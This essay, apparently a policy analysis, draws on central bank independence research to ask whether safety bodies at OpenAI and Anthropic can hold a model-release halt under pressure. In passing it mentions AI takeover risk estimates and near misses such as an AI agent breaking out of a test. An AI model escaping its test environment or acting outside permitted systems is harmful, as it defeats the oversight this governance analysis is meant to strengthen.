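A conservative appointee can still be useful alongside these schemes. In *Rogoff's "conservative" central banker restored*, Herrendorf and Lockwood consider wage setters who learn something about a shock before they sign their contracts. The temptation to inflate then varies, and a penalty or target fixed in advance may not keep up with it, so a strict banker can still help. The same probably applies to AI development, because the temptation to release a model depends on its likely sales and on rivals' actions, and the team knows something about both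 when it plans its safeguards.

New Zealand came closest to a real contract of this kind, according to Walsh's *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability*. Its 1989 law allowed the government to dismiss the central bank's governor for missing the inflation target. Inflation rose above the target range in the mid-1990s, but the governor, Don Brash, kept his job.

An AI version would be much harder to write. A penalty proportional to the harm has the same effect on a committee member's decision as multiplying the harm, so it could make an ordinary member behave like a strict one. But an expected harm of 6 might be a one-in-a-hundred chance of a harm of 600. For the member to prefer a halt that loses 10, the penalty has to average more than 4, so it must exceed 400 when the accident happens. If one unit is a million dollars, the member would owe over $400 million, or over $800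 million if investigators could trace only half of such accidents to the model. Almost no one could pay that, and a member who knows they can't will discount the threat.

The harm may also appear years after the member has left, or be so large that collecting a penalty would hardly matter. A company could instead penalise near misses, such as an AI agent breaking out of a test, which are more common and appear sooner. But members would then have a reason to want less careful searches for near misses.

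Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic pays the members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust only for their time. This removes a financial reason to favour release but adds no reward for preventing harm, so the trustees' strictness has to come from their own convictions.

### Do preferences and careers predict decisions?

Choosing a strict official is useful only if officials behave differently from one another once in office. Christopher Adolph, a political scientist, has studied whether central bankers' earlier careers predict their policies. *Paper Autonomy, Private Ambition* (Adolph 2003) used data on central bankers' careers in twenty rich democracies over half a century. *Bankers, Bureaucrats, and Central Bank Politics* (Adolph 2013) extended the work to dozens of central banks in richer and poorer countries. Adolph reports that central banks with many former financiers on their boards deliver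 lower inflation.

Adolph offers two explanations. Under the socialisation hypothesis, people absorb beliefs about good policy from their past work. Alternatively, officials may favour a sector because they hope it will employ them later. He measures officials' careers before they joined the central bank because these bear on both explanations, and he finds that earlier work in a sector strongly predicts where officials work after leaving.

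A government that already wants low inflation may appoint more financiers to its central bank. Part of the association may therefore reflect the government's wishes rather than the bankers' careers. A study of the Federal Reserve by Ulrike Malmendier, Stefan Nagel and Zhen Yan is less open to this objection because it compares members of the same committee. Members who had lived through higher inflation were more likely to vote for tighter policy, and the members' average experience of inflation helped to explain the interest rate the committee chose.

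The career explanation matters for an AI safety body because many of the people who understand advanced models best have worked for the companies that make them, and may want to do so again. Adolph's findings are a reason to look at where members expect to work next as well as what they believe, though the findings don't show that these people would be lenient about AI.

### Paul Christiano

On 9 September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its Safety and Security Committee. He had led alignment research at OpenAI, where he helped invent the method of training models on human feedback, and later headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. The OpenAI Foundation made him only a non-voting observer on the company's board, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both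 the company and the nonprofit.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three years, and listed slowing development "as necessary" among the steps companies could take.

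Two months later Christiano was more worried. In an interview published on 16 November (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk of an AI takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He also said companies should stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect them from theft. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that fixing security would take at least a few months, and possibly six to twelve. Christiano acknowledged that few people share his view and stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen.

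Rogoff's banker agrees with society about the facts but dislikes inflation more, whereas Christiano mainly thinks disaster is more likely than most of his colleagues in the industry do. Either difference leads to a halt on test day. If an expected harm of 6 assumed a 4 per cent chance of disaster, raising that chance to 10 per cent would make the expected harm 15, enough to justify a halt that loses 10. But persuasive evidence of safety could lower Christiano's estimate again, which is desirable if the evidence is sound and dangerous if the company controls it.

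His public statements help the committee even before any vote. Teams at OpenAI now know that at least one member takes the danger seriously, and they can plan accordingly.

### Ben Bernanke

On 9 July 2026, Anthropic's trust appointed Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014. He joined Neil Buddy Shah, the chair; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court.

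Bernanke has experience of keeping unpopular decisions in place. In September 2011 four Republican leaders in Congress wrote to him opposing further intervention in the economy, and the same week the Federal Reserve announced a new programme to lower long-term interest rates. The Next Web's *Anthropic puts the man who steered the Fed through 2008* (2026) suggests that his prominence makes it more damaging for Anthropic to ignore the trust.

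He is not obviously a conservative appointee, though. He is best known for flexibility in an emergency, and his stated concerns about AI are mostly economic. In remarks to the Financial Times, which the Chinese outlet Yicai summarised in July 2026, he emphasised white-collar jobs, the labour market and the financial risks of the AI investment boom. Anthropic (2026) quoted its president, Daniela Amodei, as expecting his help with the effects of AI on "workforces and economies". None of this shows how he would weigh a model's danger against the loss from halting its release.

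### One vote among several

In late 2025 the SSC had four members: Kolter; Adam D'Angelo; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former Sony executive. If all four still serve and the committee decides by majority, Christiano needs two of them to agree with him. Suppose the four multiply the harm by 1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2. The committee then votes three to two against a halt that would lose 10, however strict the fifth member is. If the member who uses 1.5 used 1.7 instead, the four would be tied and a strict fifth member would decide the vote. A strict appointee therefore changes the result only when two of the other four already support the halt.

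A member can also persuade colleagues, and Christiano's may defer to him on alignment because he knows far more about it than most directors. A committee can also compromise by asking for a shorter halt or an extra test, so one strict member may change the terms even after losing the argument. Dissent is less useful to him than it would be at the Federal Reserve, because the SSC's proceedings are confidential, while the Fed publishes how each member voted on interest rates.

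It is hard to tell from OpenAI's decisions since September how much influence he has had. The company withheld GPT-6.1 Astra 19 days after he joined, but nothing public connects him with that decision. OpenAI's *Recent news* lists the launch of another model in the series, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra the day after his interview appeared. Neither launch contradicts his proposal, which concerned research on training algorithms rather than the sale of finished models.

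Bernanke is further removed from any decision to halt. He has one vote among four trustees. The trustees elect directors, who oversee the executives. He could have considerable influence over several years, but hardly any in a dispute over next week's launch.

### Would a company appoint a strict member?

Rogoff assumes that society chooses the central banker and wants the benefits of strictness. A company has weaker reasons to choose a strict overseer. In the constructed example, a believable threat makes the company spend 2 on safeguards to prevent a harm of 6 that falls mostly on others. The company gains from the threat only if it expects to bear more than a third of that harm itself, through lawsuits, lost customers or conscience. Otherwise it will prefer a lenient overseer. When Kolter joined the SSC in 2024, OpenAI listed Altman, its chief executive, as a member of the committee that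 was supposed to oversee the company.

But appointers sometimes want stricter appointees than is good for society. *A Model of Politics and the Central Bank* (Dziuda and Pflueger, 2026) describes voters who judge a government's competence from inflation and unemployment. A central bank that is tough on inflation improves the government's chance of re-election, so governments prefer tougher bankers than would be best. An AI company may similarly want someone famous for worrying about AI risk on its board to reassure regulators and investors, especially before it goes public. Voters experience the effects of the central bank's decisions, but outsiders mostly see only a new board member's name, so the company could get most of that benefit even if the member never won a vote.

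The trust has more freedom here because existing trustees choose new ones, though Anthropic says they consult the company. Trustees can therefore appoint successors who share their approach, whether strict or lenient.

### Resigning, softening and being left out

A strict member who keeps being outvoted may resign. That can embarrass the company, as the resignations from Axon's ethics board did, but it leaves the remaining members more lenient on average. A strict member therefore has more influence by threatening to resign than by resigning, and the threat is strongest when the member is well known.

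Other appointees may stay but soften their positions. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* argued that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including the commenter and Christiano, "to behave in low-integrity ways". Christiano's conduct so far is some evidence against this. Within ten weeks of joining, he had raised his public estimate of the danger and called for a stop that would slow OpenAI's own research. But it is still early, and he has not yet had to oppose his colleagues publicly over a particular model.

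Strictness can also make a member less well informed, which is another reason for an appointee to be strict only up to a point. Suppose a test suggests an expected harm of 4, and a halt would still lose 10. A member who counts harm double treats it as 8 and allows the release, so a manager can safely report the result. A member who counts harm triple treats it as 12 and halts, so the manager has a reason to call the result inconclusive or not to run the test. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that an informed adviser generally reveals less when the adviser's and decision-maker's aims are further apart.

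OpenAI's directors had already complained of not getting the full story when they dismissed Altman in 2023. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes the journalists Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who report that the board pressed Altman on a call soon afterwards to acknowledge a pattern of deception. Christiano is harder to mislead than most directors, since he knows which tests a careful company would run and can ask for any that are missing. But he told Patel that AI companies probably can't yet assess risks or govern themselves well enough to spot trouble as it begins. If he is right, even a company that hides nothing from him may fail to give him the warning he would act on.

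## Do secure terms and legal independence survive political pressure?

A strict official can keep a halt in place only while in office. Politicians or managers who dislike the official's decisions can dismiss him or her, or wait for the term to end. Many governments have tried to prevent this at their central banks with long terms, limits on dismissal and a separate budget. Economists call these written protections legal independence. Actual independence is how free the bank is in practice, and one sign of it is how often governors lose their jobs. Economists have several decades of data on the gap between the two, which can be large.

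### Scoring a statute

Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, built an index that many later studies use or adapt. They gave 16 features of each central bank's charter a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means the most independence, and combined the scores with these weights:

| Part of the charter | Weight | What scores 1 | What scores 0 |
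|---|---|---|---|
| The governor | 0.20 | A term of over eight years, appointment by the bank's own board, no provision for dismissal, no other government job | A term of under four years, appointment by one or two ministers, dismissal at will, no rule against other jobs |
| Making policy | 0.15 | The bank decides alone, has the final word on its objectives and helps to shape the budget | The bank has no say and the government always prevails |
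| Objectives | 0.15 | Stable prices are the main or only goal, and the bank prevails if goals conflict | Stable prices are not among the stated goals |
| Lending to the government | 0.50 | The charter forbids it or limits it tightly | The charter sets no limits |

In an invented central bank charter, the cabinet appoints the governor (scored 0.25) for a six-year term (0.75). The government can dismiss the governor only for reasons unrelated to policy (0.83), and the governor can hold no other government post (1). These scores average 0.71 and add 0.14 to the bank's total score. If parliament let the government dismiss the governor at will, the dismissal score would fall to 0, but the total would fall by only 0.04. The total would fall by more, 0.05, if the charter let the bank lend to private firms as well as to the central government.

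Those weights make some sense for inflation, since a government that can borrow freely from its central bank is likely to cause it. But half the index has no counterpart in an AI safety body. A score for such a body would have to give far more weight to dismissal and to who has the final word.

Experts also disagree about what a charter means. *When Does Policy Reform Work?* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) cites a comparison of this index with a rival one by the economist Gabriel Mangano. Across the 17 countries and nine criteria that both indices covered, he judged that almost a third of the scores raised serious problems of interpretation. In nearly 60 per cent of the countries, the two teams disagreed about whether the law let the central bank buy new debt directly from the government. An International Monetary Fund paper, *A New Measure of Central Bank Independence* (2024), takes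 its weights from a survey instead of its authors' judgement, but scoring a country still requires someone to interpret its statutes.

### Legal independence and low inflation

Alesina and Summers (1993), in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, compared sixteen members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Between 1955 and 1988, inflation averaged about 3 per cent in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and about 8 per cent in Spain and New Zealand, which had the least independent. Across the sixteen countries, the correlation between independence and inflation was about −0.84. Alesina and Summers found little sign that independence affected growth or unemployment. Their result helped persuade many governments to make their central banks independent in the 1990s.

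Cargill (1996), in *The Statistical Relationship Between Inflation and Independence of the Central Bank*, argues that the correlation between central bank independence and low inflation is not statistically robust and that the records of Japan and the United States contradict it. In the 1980s Japan's central bank scored only 0.18 on the Cukierman index of legal independence and Germany's scored 0.69, but inflation averaged 3 per cent in both countries. Cukierman and colleagues collected data on up to 72 countries and found that legal independence went with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones. The two groups had almost the same median score, so weaker laws in developing countries do not explain the difference.

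Later datasets are much larger. Garriga (2016) coded central bank reforms in 182 countries between 1970 and 2012. In a later study of 118 developing countries, Garriga and Rodriguez found lower inflation where central banks had more legal independence, especially in democracies. Romelli's *The political economy of reforms in Central Bank design* covers 154 countries from 1972 to 2017 and about 370 reforms, most of which increased independence. With this much data, economists can compare a country before and after a reform instead of comparing Germany with Spain, which differ in many other ways.

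But governments choose when to reform their central banks, and one that has decided to end inflation will probably do several things at once. An independent central bank may then be a sign of the government's determination as much as a cause of lower inflation. Argentina made its central bank independent in 1992, shortly after it had tied its currency to the dollar, and the dollar link alone would have brought inflation down. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that in several countries inflation began to fall some years before the reform. *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance*, a Congressional Research Service review for the US Congress, lists reverse causation among the main objections to this literature. Another is that independence may be only the most visible step in a longer chain of causes that begins with whatever made a country want stable prices.

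### Who defends the central bank?

Posen (1995), in *Declarations Are Not Enough*, proposed a candidate for that first link. Banks and other lenders lose money when inflation reduces the real value of their loans. Where they are well organised and have access to politicians, they push for an independent central bank and defend it afterwards. Posen built an index of how effectively the financial sector could oppose inflation, based partly on how a country regulates its banks and on whether it has a federal system and many political parties. After he controlled for this index, legal independence explained little of the difference in inflation between countries. Other economists got weaker results with his index on different samples, so the financial sector may not be the constituency that matters most.

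Germany fits the broader point that independence lasts when powerful people would fight for it. The Bundesbank was reputed to be the most independent central bank in the world, but until the 1990s an ordinary majority in parliament could have changed the law governing it. In 1997 the finance minister, Theo Waigel, wanted to revalue the country's gold reserves to help Germany qualify for the euro. The Bundesbank objected publicly, voters and the press took its side, and Waigel largely backed down within days. Attacking the bank would have hurt the government, even though the bank's legal protection had not become any stronger.

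Acemoglu and colleagues argue that politicians usually adopt bad policies for a reason, such as paying off supporters, and that a new law does not remove that reason. Politicians will ignore the law if nothing else restrains them. If courts, parliaments and elections already restrain them, policy was probably reasonable before the reform, so there is little to improve. Reform should therefore help most where politicians are only partly restrained.

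They tested this on 52 countries, leaving out Africa and the former communist states. They divided the countries into three groups by how tightly the constitution constrained the government, and compared inflation before and after each central bank reform. Across the whole sample, the reforms had no clear effect. But among countries that had reformed, inflation fell noticeably in the middle group. The fall was about 24 percentage points at the sample's average inflation rate of 58 per cent, which a few hyperinflations had pushed up, and less than half that at the median rate. The reforms had no effect in the countries with the strongest constraints, such as Britain, where inflation was already low when the Bank of England became independent.

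The evidence on the weakest countries is poorer, because there were only eight of them and their results were usually not statistically distinguishable from the middle group's. Garriga and Rodriguez also found lower inflation after reforms in non-democracies. Still, a law can do very little in some countries. In 1995 Zimbabwe gave its central bank its own budget and made controlling inflation its only goal, yet the country later had one of the worst hyperinflations in history.

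Even a successful reform can move political pressure somewhere else. Colombia made its central bank independent in 1991, and inflation fell. President Ernesto Samper later needed allies to avoid impeachment, after it emerged that the Cali drug cartel had helped fund his 1994 campaign. He could not hand out cheap central bank credit, as an earlier president in political trouble had been able to, but government spending rose and public employees, especially teachers, got large pay rises between 1995 and 1998. Acemoglu and colleagues call this a seesaw effect and find some evidence of it in other countries, though it is weaker than their evidence on inflation. Similarly, if a committee can block only releases, an AI company might use a blocked model more heavily in its own research.

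### How long governors last

The simplest test of whether a central bank governor's legal term is secure is how long governors actually stay in office. Cukierman and colleagues counted how often each country changed its governor between 1950 and 1989. They reasoned that independence suffers seriously somewhere above 0.2 to 0.25 changes a year, when average tenure falls below four to five years, because governors then change more often than governments do and each government can pick its own.

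| Country, 1980–89 | Legal independence | Changes of governor a year | Average inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.69 | 0.10 | 3 |
| United States | 0.48 | 0.10 | 5 |
| Turkey | 0.46 | 0.40 | 41 |
| Argentina | 0.40 | 1.00 | 143 |
| Iceland | 0.34 | 0.00 | 32 |
| Japan | 0.18 | 0.30 | 3 |

The inflation figures are logarithmic, so Turkey's 41 means about 51 per cent a year and Argentina's 143 means about 320 per cent. The central banks of Turkey and the United States had almost equal legal independence. Argentina's law gave the central bank governor a four-year term, but governors traditionally offered to resign whenever the government or even the finance minister changed, and they lasted about a year on average.

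Across all the countries, the ranking by legal independence had no correlation with the ranking by governor turnover, and the length of the legal term explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in turnover. In developing countries, turnover predicted inflation but the legal index did not.

Turnover is also an imperfect measure of independence. A governor who always obeys the government will never be fired, and Cukierman and colleagues suspect this explains the low turnover in Iceland. Inflation may cause high turnover as well as result from it. Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and Jakob de Haan studied governors in up to 137 countries from 1970 onwards, and found that a governor was more likely to lose the job when inflation was high or the country was politically unstable. Some of those governors were presumably bad at the job, and a government deserves no credit for keeping a bad governor.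 A dismissal is therefore stronger evidence of weak independence when it follows a decision the government disliked.

Politicians can also influence central bank governors without dismissing them. The economist Carola Binder searched country reports on 118 central banks from 2010 to 2018 for accounts of political pressure. At any given time, about one bank in ten was reportedly under pressure, nearly always to loosen policy. The targets included banks with high legal independence, and inflation tended to be higher where there was pressure. The reports include only pressure that analysts had heard about, so they probably miss some that was applied in private.

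Thomas Drechsel, an economist at the University of Maryland, counted the meetings and calls with Federal Reserve officials listed in American presidents' daily schedules from 1933 to 2016. Richard Nixon had about 160 and Bill Clinton only six. Many of these contacts involved no pressure, so Drechsel used Nixon's campaign for lower interest rates before the 1972 election, which the White House tapes document, to identify what pressure looks like in the data. He estimates that half as much pressure as Nixon applied, kept up for six months, raises American prices by roughly 8 per cent in the long run, without lasting benefit to growth or jobs.

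The estimate relies heavily on one unusual episode. But Arthur Burns, the chair whom Nixon pressed, served for eight years with full legal protection, and no one could tell from his tenure alone that he was under pressure. Cukierman and colleagues suggest that a government even has some reason to appoint a governor known for independence and then use up that reputation, citing Burns as the example.

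### Turkey's governors

Turkey reformed its central bank in 2001, after a financial crisis. The new law gave the governor a five-year term and allowed dismissal only on narrow grounds. In July 2018, when the country moved to a presidential system, government decrees removed the fixed term from the law and gave the president control of the appointment.

President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who believes that high interest rates cause inflation, soon used this power. In July 2019 he dismissed Murat Çetinkaya, who had kept the main interest rate at 24 per cent. The next governor, Murat Uysal, cut rates sharply and lost his job in November 2020, when the lira was at a record low. Naci Ağbal then raised rates to win back investors' trust. Erdoğan dismissed him in March 2021, two days after an increase to 19 per cent, and the lira fell by as much as 15 per cent when markets reopened. Under the fourth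 governor, Şahap Kavcıoğlu, the bank cut the rate to 14 per cent by the end of the year, even though inflation was rising. By October 2022 annual inflation had passed 85 per cent.

Erdoğan replaced Kavcıoğlu in June 2023, the fourth change of governor in four years. That turnover was at least four times the rate that Cukierman and colleagues regarded as dangerous. The bank then raised its interest rate to 45 per cent within eight months. Its legal position had not improved, but Erdoğan had become willing to tolerate higher rates.

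This case combined two of the four routes of reversal. The government first rewrote the rules, which let the president replace the governor a year later. A secure term protects an official only while the law granting it stays in place, so the earlier objection that a government can undo a delegation applied in full. The case also shows that dismissing one official weakens others. After Ağbal's dismissal, investors had little reason to think that any governor could keep rates high for long, whatever the governor intended.

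### Removal "for cause" in the United States

Many American officials besides the Federal Reserve's governors had "for cause" protection, and most of them could be dismissed only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office. In 1933 Franklin Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), because they disagreed about policy. After Humphrey died, his executor sued for the unpaid salary. The protection rested on the Supreme Court's unanimous 1935 ruling in that case, *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, that Congress could limit the president's power to remove members of commissions like the FTC.

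After returning to office in 2025, Donald Trump dismissed dozens of officials whom these laws covered. In June he removed one of them, Christopher Hanson of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), without giving a cause. The NRC is one of the closest existing equivalents to an AI safety agency. It decides who may build or run a nuclear reactor and can order a plant to shut down. Three weeks before removing Hanson, Trump had ordered the NRC to speed up its decisions on new reactors. Nobody has shown that Hanson was dismissed over a particular safety decision, but every remaining commissioner now knew that the president could remove them despite the statute.

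The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) summarises the Supreme Court case over Trump's removal of Rebecca Slaughter from the FTC. On 29 June 2026 the court ruled against Slaughter by six votes to three and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so anyone who uses that power must answer to the president and be removable at will. The court did not fully define executive power, but it said that an agency uses it when it "'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties". This includes issuing binding rules, judging cases in-house and suing in the government's name.

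On the same day, however, the court voted five to four in *Trump v. Cook* to uphold the protection for Federal Reserve governors. Trump had tried to dismiss one of them, Lisa Cook, in August 2025 over allegations, which she denies, that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. The court let her stay while the case continues. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the majority held that a governor is entitled to notice of the charges and a chance to answer them, and that courts can review the president's reasons. The majority also set a "substantial threshold" for cause, which depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties.

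The majority treated the Federal Reserve differently because of its history. Congress had created the First and Second Banks of the United States in the country's early decades and kept both largely free of political control, and the court saw the Federal Reserve as their successor. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, dissenting, saw "serious tension" between the two decisions. The Federal Reserve's exception is the only one so far, but it may be safer than the five-to-four vote suggests. Of the four dissenters, only Justice Clarence Thomas indicated that he might strike down the protection. The others mainly objected that the court was settling such questions too early in the case.

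Cook's position is still uncertain, because the court did not decide whether the allegations against her are sufficient cause. It also noted that Trump could try again with proper notice. ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reports that the White House set up a three-member "committee of inquiry" to recommend whether he should do so. All three members belong to his administration, and one is his chief economic adviser, Kevin Hassett. In November, Cook refused to appear at the committee's December hearing, and her lawyer called the committee a façade for a decision already made.

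The law has not stopped the president from trying to remove a central banker, but it has slowed him down. In mid-November 2026, almost fifteen months after the first attempt, Cook still had her vote. Slaughter had won in the lower courts, but the Supreme Court let her removal take effect while it considered the case. For a safety body, whether officials stay in office during a lawsuit could matter more than the final ruling. Most halts so far have lasted for weeks or months, so an official who stays in office during a long lawsuit can see one through. Winning back pay two years later would be too late for that.

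### A new federal AI agency

If Congress created a commission with the power to stop the training or release of AI models, *Trump v. Slaughter* would almost certainly let the president dismiss its members at will. A commission that forbids a company to release a model is executing a mandate against a private party about as directly as it could. AI regulation also has no counterpart from the 1790s that might qualify it for the Federal Reserve's exception. Long terms would still help to keep experienced people in place, but only if the president chose to respect those terms.

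Congress can still create an independent body that lacks the power to order a halt. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers* quotes Roberts as writing that Congress may set up independent agencies "to assist it with its functions". A body that tested AI models and reported to Congress might therefore keep secure terms. It could warn the public that a model was dangerous, but someone answerable to the president would have to order the halt.

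The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could also require a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a simple majority, before an agency acts. It could also rely on the Senate's power to confirm new members. The service warns that such rules can make an agency slow or unable to act.

For an AI agency, the effect of these rules would depend on what happens when the agency does nothing. Suppose it has five members and needs four votes to act. If companies may release any model that the agency has not stopped, two members can prevent a halt. If companies need the agency's approval first, two members can block a release. The president could dismiss those two, but the other three would still be one vote short, and the model would stay unreleased until the Senate confirmed a replacement who favoured release. This protection works only if the law requires four votes,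 not four-fifths of the remaining members.

An approval requirement would block even a harmless model whenever the agency had too few members to approve it, and the Senate could deliberately leave seats empty. A president could also tell the agency not to enforce the requirement, since enforcement is an executive power. But a company that released a model without the legally required approval would risk prosecution under the next president, a risk it would not face if the agency had merely failed to order a halt.

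The ruling binds only federal agencies. A state such as California could still protect the terms of its own AI commissioners if the state constitution allowed it.

### When nothing happens

Monthly inflation figures help protect a central bank, because a politician who undermines it may soon have to explain rising prices. Legal drafting cannot give an AI safety body the same protection, because nobody can be sure that the accident a halt was meant to prevent would have happened.

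Central banks have the same difficulty with their other main task, preventing financial crises. Andrew Bailey is the governor of the Bank of England, which regulates banks as well as setting interest rates. In *Central bank independence*, a speech at Columbia University in April, Bailey (2026) argued that independence is much less secure for this task. He observed that no single number measures financial stability and that success "comes when nothing happens". Wilkins (2026) similarly calls success in this area "often counterfactual", a point she takes from Daniel Tarullo, a former governor of the Federal Reserve.

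Bailey's second reason was that an interest rate affects everyone a little, whereas a bank capital requirement affects particular firms a lot, and they lobby against it. In his experience, the challenge is most forceful when a regulator tells an individual firm to do something it would not have chosen. He concluded that independence in this area is "not robust enough". An order to halt one company's model has both problems, because its benefit is invisible and most of the burden falls on one company, which knows whom to blame.

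Suppose a committee halts ten models, each with a 1% chance of causing a disaster. Releasing all ten would have caused no disaster about 90% of the time, so the halts would usually look like false alarms even if every risk estimate was right. A more lenient committee that released all ten would usually look wise. As long as the strict committee kept halting dangerous models, its critics could go on believing that it was too cautious.

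Bailey also noticed that the pressure follows a cycle. Right after a crisis, people want strict rules. As the memory fades, lobbying grows, although quiet years are the best time to build up defences. When he once quoted the economist Hyman Minsky's warning that people always come to believe a new era has arrived, a listener suggested it was time to retire Minsky's ideas. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra when its own security failures had just been in the news and caution was popular. A halt after two years without a serious incident would be harder to defend, and so a better test of commitment.

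Bailey proposes tying financial stability to something people can recognise, namely that a pound in one bank account is always worth the same as a pound in another. An AI safety body could look for something similar, such as a published count of how often AI agents act outside the systems they are allowed to use. The count would give outsiders something to follow between disasters, but it would not measure the danger from a new kind of model, and a company that wanted to avoid bad numbers could look less hard for incidents.

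A body with no visible successes needs defenders who care about it anyway. In a second speech in September, *The institutional form of independent central banks* (2026), Bailey argued that support for a central bank should come from society as a whole, because a bank that seems to serve one group loses its legitimacy. If Posen is right, though, an organised group with money at stake usually does the defending. The people a halt protects are mostly strangers who will never know they were in danger. Insurers, banks and hospitals already employ lobbyists and have more concrete reasons to want dangerous models held back, particularly after a year of AI-assisted cyberattacks, but they are also among the customers waiting for the next model.

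## How well protected are the safety bodies at OpenAI and Anthropic?

No statute protects a safety body inside a company. Its independence depends on charters, contracts and promises that the company helped to write, not all of which are public. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release directly, but most of its members also sit on the board of the company they oversee. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is more separate from the company, but it cannot stop anything itself.

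### What OpenAI promised California

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit kept control through a special class of shares. OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, not to object. In return they asked for promises, which the California Attorney General (2025) recorded in a memorandum of understanding.

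Under the memorandum, the SSC can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. OpenAI also promised that a contract between the company and the nonprofit would give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. When the company's directors decide these matters, they must consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not stockholders' financial interests.

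That rule excludes an argument about lost sales, but a director who wants a release can usually restate it as an argument about the mission, by saying that revenue pays for safety research or that a delay may help a less careful rival. The nonprofit also has money at stake. It owned 26 per cent of the company at the restructuring, and it will receive more shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) warns that this could bias the committee towards speed.

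The same statement is fairly positive about the committee. OpenAI's first plan, from December 2024, would have left the nonprofit to run charitable projects with no special say over the company. Not For Private Gain considers the approval right the most important improvement on that plan.

### Release, training and internal use

The committee's explicit power to halt covers only release. But the memorandum also describes the committee as "overseeing and reviewing" safety practices in "model development and deployment", and the approval right refers back to that description. The committee could argue that development includes training, so the company needs approval for a dangerous training run, but the company could answer that "up to and including" makes a halt on release the strongest measure available.

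Two other documents might settle the question: the contract that creates the approval right, and a September 2024 resolution in which the nonprofit's board set out the committee's powers. OpenAI had published neither when Not For Private Gain reviewed its compliance in September 2026, and it had not said which decisions it counts as "safety and security". The memorandum also ties the approval right to "current practice" before the restructuring, which is of little help unless the reader knows what that practice was.

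It is just as doubtful whether the committee's authority covers internal use. If "released" has its ordinary, narrow meaning, a model that only employees can use has not been released, and the committee could not stop its use.

### Who could undo the committee's decision?

The company's managers cannot override the committee on a release without breaking the agreement. The nonprofit's full board probably can, because a board can normally take back powers it has given to a committee. In September 2026 that board had ten members, nine of whom, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. Christiano's arrival made it nine of eleven, if the OpenAI Foundation is right that he only observes the company's board. Three of the committee's five members serve on both boards, assuming its earlier members remain.

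The memorandum does little to stop the board from replacing committee members. It bars the chair from sitting on the company's board and names Kolter as chair at the time of the restructuring. It sets no term for him or any other member, and it does not specify who may remove them or on what grounds. It therefore does not rule out dismissal at will, which receives the lowest score for dismissal rules in the index of central bank charters that Cukierman and colleagues built.

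Investors would find it much harder to remove directors. According to Not For Private Gain, stockholders can remove directors of the company by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the directors in any twelve months. The nonprofit's stake has probably fallen to between 22 and 26 per cent since OpenAI raised more money. If the nonprofit voted against a removal, between 86 and 90 per cent of the other shares would have to vote for it. A director removed this way would keep their seat on the committee, which belongs to the nonprofit, and the nonprofit alone would choose the replacement on the company's board.

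Rewriting the committee's powers is easier. The nonprofit must give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, but it doesn't need consent. The memorandum sets no minimum notice period for such a change, though it requires 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to move either headquarters out of California. If the company and the nonprofit materially amend the approval contract, they only have to send the amendment to the attorney general "promptly". Largely the same directors sit on both sides of that contract, so requiring both parties to agree is a weak protection.

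The attorney general would still have legal options. Under the memorandum, the committee "will continue to have" its power over releases, and neither party can end the agreement without the other's written consent. California could argue in court that OpenAI had broken the agreement by removing the power, even if OpenAI had given notice. Not For Private Gain says the attorneys general can also step in under charity law if the committee allows the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. These options deter OpenAI from abolishing the committee, but they are less useful in a dispute over one launch, because a lawsuit could easily last longer than the halt.

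OpenAI has a reasonable defence of the overlapping boards. Its directors know the business, and they have to follow the mission on safety whichever board they are on. The memorandum promises that a majority of the company's directors will be independent and provide "strong, objective oversight", and it requires directors who serve on both boards to take annual training in their duties. Kolter's testimony that the committee met no pushback over its two delays also supports the design.

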